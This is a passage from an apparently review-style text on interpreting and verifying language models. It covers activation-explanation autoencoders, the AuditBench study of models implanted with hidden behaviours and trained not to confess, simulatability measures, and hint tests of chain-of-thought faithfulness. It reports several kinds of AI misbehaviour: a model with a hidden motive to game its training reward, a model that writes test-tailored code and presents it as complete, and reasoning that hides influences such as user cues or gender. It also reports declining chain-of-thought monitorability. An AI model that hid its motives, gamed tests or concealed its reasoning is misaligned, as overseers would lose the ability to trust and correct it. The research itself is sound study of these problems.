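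Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and for most of what goes on inside a model nobody has them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way round this. A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs of text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The verbalizer's reward is

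*r* = −‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²,

where *ĥ*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The closer it is to the original, the higher the reward, and nobody has to know what the activation means.

The verbalizer writes nonsense without initial training, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both parts on those descriptions. After this training, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average activation would score 0%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

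A sparse autoencoder also has to rebuild the activation, but from a list of features instead of from English. Although the list is harder to read, it comes from a simple calculation on the activation, which leaves less room for invention. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led a verbalizer to write a given sentence.

One case study resembles a research agent's work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Someone reading the run record would see the mismatch but not the reason for it. The verbalizer's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer, and a circuit-level method supported this.

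The researchers also steered Claude by editing an explanation. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese throughout the explanation. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference to Claude's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often wrote "mouse" or "house", although the researchers count only about half the attempts as successful.

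### False details

Many details in these explanations are wrong. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four natural-language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge who saw only the explanations could correctly answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, 79–86% of the time. Yet more than three-quarters of the claims in the explanations contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Some unsupported claims might still be true of the model's internal processing, but that wouldn't justify errors such as getting a person's name wrong, as one explanation did three times.

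Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, convincingly explain how this can happen. The reward depends only on whether the text identifies the activation, and a text can do that without describing the activation correctly. If the verbalizer always names the same wrong king when a passage is about a certain Korean dynasty, the reconstructor can learn that this king's name indicates that dynasty.

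Lek and colleagues retrained such readers and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their test scores rose early in training, but some fell later while reconstruction kept improving. The results from Lek and colleagues and from Bazzani and Mossing are what you'd expect if identifying an activation and explaining it are different skills.

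The explanations contain useful information. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with the explanations, so a stronger model reading the text may sometimes be the better tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and try to confirm their findings by other methods.

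### Models with implanted behaviours

Researchers can't look up what a model was representing, so they test concept-reading tools on models to which they have given a secret. In one set of tests, Karvonen and colleagues used models that give hints about a word without saying it. Their oracle found the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that used the model's internals found it 4% of the time. On models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best such earlier method 52%.

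Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The habits all came from a hidden motive to do whatever the model believed its training would score highly. Without access to the training data, an auditing agent with a natural-language autoencoder discovered the motive in 12–15% of its attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

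Those tests used only a few kinds of secret. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with 40,000 made-up documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which gives four models per behaviour.

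An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, wrote 25,000 tokens and ended with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without reading activations, by having another model write a variety of openings for the suspect model to continue.

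Tools that used activations helped most on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools averaged 46.9% on those models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for the tool that wrote openings. On models with the stronger training, the activation tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

Tools that read a model's internal activity had some clear successes. Chat alone exposed one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and adding an activation oracle raised it to 14, although two prompting tools reached 15.

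Steering towards honesty, which had looked promising in 2023, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It made the models more likely to confess, but often to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and didn't use it. One model wrote code tailored to pass particular tests and presented it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder's output included features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools.

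Sheshadri and colleagues accept that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of what a model represents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) later tested three activation readers that had helped with implanted behaviours and found that they did not help with naturally occurring ones.

Scientists also face practical limits. A natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and an agent's run can be much longer. Users of commercial models usually can't see the activations at all. But suppose a chemist screens compounds with an open model, and explanations of its activations mention toxicity at several tokens just before the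 model rejects a compound. The chemist would then have a good reason to change that compound's toxicity figure and run the model again.

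## Asking models to explain their own answers

The easiest way to find out why a model rejected a compound is to ask it. Users can do this even with commercial models whose activations they can't see. The reply may be wrong, as it was when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, but other explanations may still be useful. Researchers can test how useful explanations are by measuring simulatability, or how well they help people predict the model's other answers.

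### Predicting the next answer

Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and bacon is pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when they asked, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

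To test this on a larger scale, the researchers had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. Annotators decided which answer the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers dropped questions where it implied none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's actual answer matched the implied one. It was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, and whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made little difference.

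The measure distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But people's ratings of how good an explanation seemed had a correlation of only 0.01 with its precision, so training models to write explanations that people like probably wouldn't make the explanations more precise.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because nobody measured how well the annotators would have done without the explanations. On yes-or-no questions, even random guesses are right half the time.

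Another problem is that a follow-up question can depend on beliefs the explanation doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues gave their question-writing models worked examples to imitate. In one, a robot says that a bee hummingbird couldn't balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up asks whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it, but the explanation doesn't give the bill's weight. If the robot believed that a bill weighs half a gram, it would answer no. A reader who knew that a bill weighs about 1 gram would predict yes, and the explanation would lose a point even though the robot had compared weights exactly as it said.

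If the follow-up questions are too similar to the original, a reader can usually answer them correctly by repeating the first answer, without any explanation. So depending on the follow-ups, the test can measure the explanation, the model's general knowledge or the reader's willingness to repeat an answer.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to fix both problems. They also wanted a test that would keep working as models improved, since leading models were mostly no longer misled by the hints that earlier faithfulness tests relied on.

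Their test, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses existing datasets. A model receives a description of, say, a heart patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its prediction. A second model, the predictor, receives the same description, the first model's answer and a description of a similar patient from the same dataset. It predicts the first model's answer for the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

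The similar patient differs in at most two features, such as cholesterol and blood pressure. The explanation could have mentioned either of them, so the predictor needs to guess less about the model's other beliefs. The second description also comes from the dataset, so it should be realistic. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changed one feature at a time, it produced a description of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

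If *b* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *a* is its accuracy with it, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

NSG = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Suppose an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. The predictor was wrong 20% of the time without the explanation, and the explanation removed 6 of those 20 percentage points, so the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. An NSG of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means it made prediction worse.

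A good explanation can still have a low NSG. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave more consistently with its own explanations. This made the model easier to predict even without reading the explanations, with accuracy rising from 73.0% to 78.5%, and so lowered its NSG.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, and the others covered employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The dilemmas have no fixed list of features, so the researchers paired scenarios that involved the same kinds of people. They averaged the results over five predictors.

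| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

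Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but size made little difference among the rest, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest.

The gain depends on the predictor. Without explanations, predictors often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't, and explanations roughly halved this error for the weaker ones. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate predictor, rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of about 23%. A scientist who already knows her tool well might also gain less than average.

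NSG depends even more on the subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where several models' explanations made prediction worse.

Some of the remaining errors occur because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, not because of the explanation. The researchers estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

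The models also stated how confident they were. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 8.9 for medium confidence and 2.9 for low. The other commercial models were also easier to predict from high-confidence explanations than from medium-confidence ones. Across all the models, however, answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be right.

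A model's reasoning can be predictable and still be bad. In another of Chen and colleagues' worked examples, the robot answers that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks, and its explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. This reasoning is absurd, but a reader will correctly predict from it that the robot will give the same answer for pigs. Similarly, GPT-5.2's explanations made its answers easier to predict, but it answered fewer than 60% of the heart disease questions correctly.

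### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predicted the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 9% of cases for the leading models and about 15% for the smallest. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

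In the clearest example, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a self-driving car should do after its brakes failed. The car could continue ahead into a concrete barrier, killing the four people inside: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Or it could swerve and kill four pedestrians who were crossing on a red signal: two female doctors, a female executive and another woman.

GPT-5.2 chose to continue into the barrier. Its explanation, which did not mention gender, was that four people would die either way, but swerving would create a new hazard for people outside the car. The explanation also included the principles that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into an occupied crossing when a car can't brake, and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when there is an alternative, even if they are crossing illegally.

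The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although every reason it had given for choosing the barrier still applied and a reader would expect it to make the same choice again. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation for the first.

In both versions the four men die and the four women live. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, while a principle against swerving explains only the first. But each model answered each version only once, and in a different dilemma GPT-5.2's answer explicitly described its choice between two equal groups as arbitrary. One pair of answers is therefore good evidence that the stated principle didn't determine the choices, but weaker evidence that gender did.

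Hidden social bias doesn't seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer dataset, they were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy. The researchers think models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the features that matter for the task.

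In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her occupation as the main reason. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but the model gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. Both features changed at once, so the pair doesn't show which one mattered.

### Explanations from other models

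Any reasonable explanation might help the predictor, either by giving it more context or by making it stick to the original answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having been there less than three years, and Claude on her low salary in an entry-level job, given her age and degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that a similar employee, who had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years, would stay, while Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer about this second employee when they had that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when they had the other model's.

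The average difference was much smaller. A model's own explanations gave a higher NSG than the substitutes in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes. Across the families, substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain that a model's own explanations did, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

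The researchers interpret the rest as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer, so access to written reasoning can't fully explain it.

However, the substitute explanations came from models explaining their own answers, and none of these models had studied the model it was standing in for. Someone who had seen a few hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might well have noticed how much weight it gave to time in the job. So the comparison doesn't rule out that an observer could get this information from the model's behaviour.

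In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues accept more than one explanation. Models may be able to introspect on their reasoning, or may simply have learned facts about themselves during training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds another possibility for experiments in which models predict their own answers. A model could work out what it would say and then report the result, much as you can imagine eating a dish and tell that you'd dislike it without knowing why.

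Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable. *Would this change your answer?* found no sign of it when a second model learned from the same data about the first. An explanation that helps someone predict what a research tool will do is useful wherever the information came from, so the dispute matters less for checking these tools than it might seem.

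### People as predictors

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, but a scientist will often read the explanation herself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people and two model judges. The participants saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and predicted its answers to follow-up questions, with and without seeing its explanations.

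The explanations raised the participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. This is an NSG of about 5%, in Mayne and colleagues' terms. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is a bad combination for anyone hoping that explanations will help people catch errors.

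Explanations helped when they included a rule that applied directly to the follow-up. They helped less when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a participant abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail. One participant noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

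The model judges gained much more, about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. This may be partly because the judges, unlike the people, could decline to guess. An explanation that persuaded a judge to guess could then raise the judge's score even if it didn't make the judge better at predicting.

The results here varied with the kind of follow-up question too. People's accuracy fell by 2 points on follow-ups written by GPT-3.5 and rose by 6 on follow-ups that added relevant facts to the original question. Those differences could easily be due to chance because there were 100 predictions of each kind, but the model judges' gains also varied with how the researchers made the questions.

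The human results are consistent with Mayne and colleagues', since both studies found that explanations helped on average. The sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, because Hong and Roth used an older model and general-knowledge questions, where the dollar-bill problem can return. Still, a large gain for a model that reads explanations doesn't guarantee a large gain for a person.

### Finding where the answer changes

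An earlier paper with the same first author seems harder to reconcile with the positive case. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models what would have to be different for them to give the other answer. A doctor might naturally ask this about a patient whom a model has classed as high-risk.

The researchers used small problems, such as predicting whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They asked each model about every combination of values, which showed exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to edit each case so that its own answer would change, and tested the edited case in a new conversation.

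When asked for any edit that would work, the models nearly always found one, but it was often extreme. To make a house expensive enough, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of everything else. That edit works, but it reveals almost nothing about where o3's cutoff is.

When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. In a similar task about incomes, the share of successful edits fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the exact smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

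Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because o3 scored 100% on a separate test of which case was closest to the original. Inconsistent answers can't explain it either, because when the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

A more likely reason is that the models weren't trying to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, none explicitly considered what the model's own answer would be, and the reasoning often treated the decision as if it belonged to some other model. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation.

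These findings are compatible with the 2026 results because the two papers measure different things. Suppose a model classes a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high-risk, and its answer would change only at 120 or below. If its explanation gives blood pressure as the main factor, a reader can correctly predict that a reading of 110 would change the answer. But the model might still get the threshold wrong, giving 130 when asked for the smallest change that would alter its answer.

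The 2026 test couldn't have detected this kind of mistake, because Mayne, Kang and colleagues grouped numbers into bands such as "normal" and "high". Together, the two papers suggest that whatever models know about their own decisions is fairly coarse.

The 2025 paper tested models that are now old, and the prompting method also makes some difference. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of prompting open models for such edits. Keeping the model's original answer in the conversation produced the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 settings. The edits that looked most like a human's were not always the most faithful.

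If a chemist wants to know how toxic a compound must be before her tool rejects it, she would do better to try a range of toxicity figures than to ask the tool.

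## Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a chemist who uses a research tool often gets an explanation without asking for one. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) suggest that people rely on this text, despite its known problems, because it is easy to get and usually plausible.

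Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Someone multiplying 4,817 by 236 on paper needs the partial products to get the total, and a model may need its written steps in the same way. But it may also reach its answer in some other way and write reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cuts a model's written reasoning short to test whether the answer depends on it. The model answers from only the first sentence, then from the first two, and so on. If it already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences probably didn't produce that answer. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

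Written reasoning can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it, since a model could reach an answer immediately and then accurately describe how it did so. When the answer does depend on the written reasoning, the text can still leave out something important.

### Planting a hint

To find out whether a model's reasoning leaves something out, researchers need to know of something that influenced its answer, and the easiest way is to add an influence to the prompt themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2023 and found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Instead, the models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach the suggested conclusion.

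Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, 198 of them on graduate-level science. It works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a wrong answer. For example, tell the model that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is B.
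3. See whether the answer has changed to B. If the model still says C, or has moved to D, drop the case, because there is no sign that the cue worked.
4. In the remaining cases, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

Other cues included a claim that the model had chosen B in an earlier conversation, and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. The cues that added text to the prompt changed the answer to the suggested one 10,276 times, or about a third of attempts. A judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size.

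These results are much better than the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 that Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025, but most of the apparent progress may come from changes in the test. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%. Young's likely explanations for the difference are that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025) provide better evidence that training in reasoning helps. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, they compared models within one study and found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models.

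The definition of acknowledgement matters a great deal for the professor cue. A looser method, which accepted almost any mention of the professor, passed 97.3% of the reasoning. Only 53.9% passed when the judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Presumably many models mentioned the professor's opinion and then presented the same answer as their own conclusion.

Models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often, 79.4% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer least often, 35.5% of the time. The high rate for answer keys is little help to scientists, who rarely give their tools stolen answer keys but often mention what they or their supervisors expect to find.

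It also helps to read the reasoning and not just the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Unfaithful or just incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that this experiment is too harsh. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a large neural network, so written reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

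In one study, researchers gave three small models the hint test, and at least 80% of the reasoning failed it. They then replaced the failed reasoning with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. The answers that changed had depended on the written reasoning, even though it never mentioned the hint. A further analysis found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that doesn't mention it. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is B might lead a model to write arguments for B, and those arguments might lead it to answer B.

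Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor cue, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of acknowledging the cue at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete, because a model that was simply unfaithful shouldn't improve with more attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly raised the chance of acknowledging cues hidden in formatting or metadata.

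But a model doesn't have to be very open to do well on this measure. If it acknowledges the cue in only 14% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in 16 is

1 − 0.86¹⁶ ≈ 0.91.

A scientist normally reads one attempt.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But whether the omission matters depends on what was left out. Suppose a chemist tells a tool that she hopes a compound will be promising, and the tool calls it promising for that reason, but its written reasoning discusses only solubility and toxicity. That reasoning will mislead her whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

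### Training a model to mention the hint

Hase and Potts trained models to acknowledge cues that influence their answers. They gave a model each question with and without a cue. A second model read the question with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to admit the cue's influence. Hase and Potts then trained it to write more like the reasoning that allowed correct predictions and less like the reasoning that didn't.

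This training doesn't discourage a model from following the cue. In one example, a user asked whether a woman was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and added that they thought she wasn't. Before training, the model answered no because the offence was minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and still answered no.

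Hase and Potts scored the second model's predictions with

G = √(share of swayed answers caught × share of unswayed answers cleared),

so it couldn't do well by assuming that every cue had worked, or that none had. On one general-knowledge benchmark, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 35 points. On a set of logic problems, the share of swayed answers caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

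They also tried the method without cues, asking the second model to predict answers to related questions. A language model had written these questions by, for example, changing "most" to "least" or a mixture of minerals to a mixture of gases. Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not at all on the general-knowledge benchmark. On two of the other four datasets, the gain came from the answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning texts.

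The 35 points and the 2 points are on different scales, and predictions about related questions were already fairly accurate, so they had less room to improve. But Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two settings, so models that had learned to admit to cues did not become easier to predict on related questions. Even within the cue setting, the training barely worked for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The score for those rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%.

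The difference may be partly because a model can mention a cue in a single sentence. The text has to describe much more of how the model reasons for a reader to predict its answers to related questions. A good score on the hint test is therefore evidence that a model will mention the kind of cue researchers plant, but only weak evidence that the rest of its written reasoning is faithful. That evidence is even weaker once developers train their models on such cues.

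### Unfaithful reasoning without hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They asked 15 models pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared.

When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. By the same argument, it should have answered yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. Instead it usually answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Someone who read only one of these arguments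 might find it persuasive.

The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one than on the other, leaned towards yes or no across similar questions, and erred in that direction. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5% were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. Longer reasoning made Claude slightly less faithful, because it began to invent reasons for answers to questions it had earlier declined to answer.

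The low rates are reassuring, but the test finds only contradictions. A model with a hidden bias that gave consistent answers would pass.

Some of the failures may occur because rewording a question leads a model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for a film, and then reason faithfully from them. Arcuschin and colleagues can't rule this out. But for the typical model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed in 18% of the unfaithful pairs. They also found signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

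Their other experiment used problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found that *n* = 1 works. It then tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and claimed that "careful examination" had turned up no solutions for any larger *n*. The answer was right, but the model did not write anything close to a proof. When the researchers showed it that step in a new conversation, it recognised that the step was invalid.

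### Reasoning that models don't need to write down

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and this seems to come partly from their basic training in predicting text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't depend on the later training that teaches models to solve science problems or write code.

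Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing the reasoning down, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, but they expect this to become harder as models improve.

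That could happen quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures come from one dataset of OpenAI's own code, so the rate may differ for other kinds of text.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without written working.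 According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Suppose a research tool shows its working for a calculation that would take such a student 20 minutes. With the earlier models, a reader could assume that the answer depended on the working, because those models couldn't have done the calculation without it. GPT-6 Astra might have been able to, so a reader can no longer infer from the problem's difficulty that it used the steps it wrote, though it may have.

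### Errors and flawless reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading a model's reasoning can still be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. But Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones.

Suppose a tool writes that compound A is safer than compound B because a smaller dose of A is toxic. A smaller toxic dose means that A is more toxic, so if nothing else in the text supports the ranking, the written argument fails and the chemist needs other evidence before she relies on the ranking. The ranking could still be right, since a model can reach a right answer by a bad argument, as Claude did on the Putnam problem. The model also may not have used the mistaken step to produce the ranking.

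If the reasoning has no errors and she can check every premise and step, the argument supports the conclusion however the model reached it, just as a valid proof does. In most empirical work, though, the premises include a selection of evidence. She can't tell from the text which studies the tool left out, or whether it would have argued just as well for B if she had asked whether B was safer.

The tool's reasoning also may not show whether her own expectations swayed the answer. Suppose she mentions her prediction in 100 prompts and this changes 30 of the answers. If the reasoning shows her influence as often as the reasoning of Young's models showed the professor's, it will do so for about 16 of the 30. That leaves 84 answers whose reasoning shows no such influence, and about 14 of them, or one in six, will have changed because of her prediction.

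## Changing the prompt to find what caused a behaviour

The chemist could find most of those 14 answers by deleting her prediction from the prompts and running them again. But a model's answers also vary from run to run, so a single changed answer could be due to chance. A safer test would be to run both versions of each prompt many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

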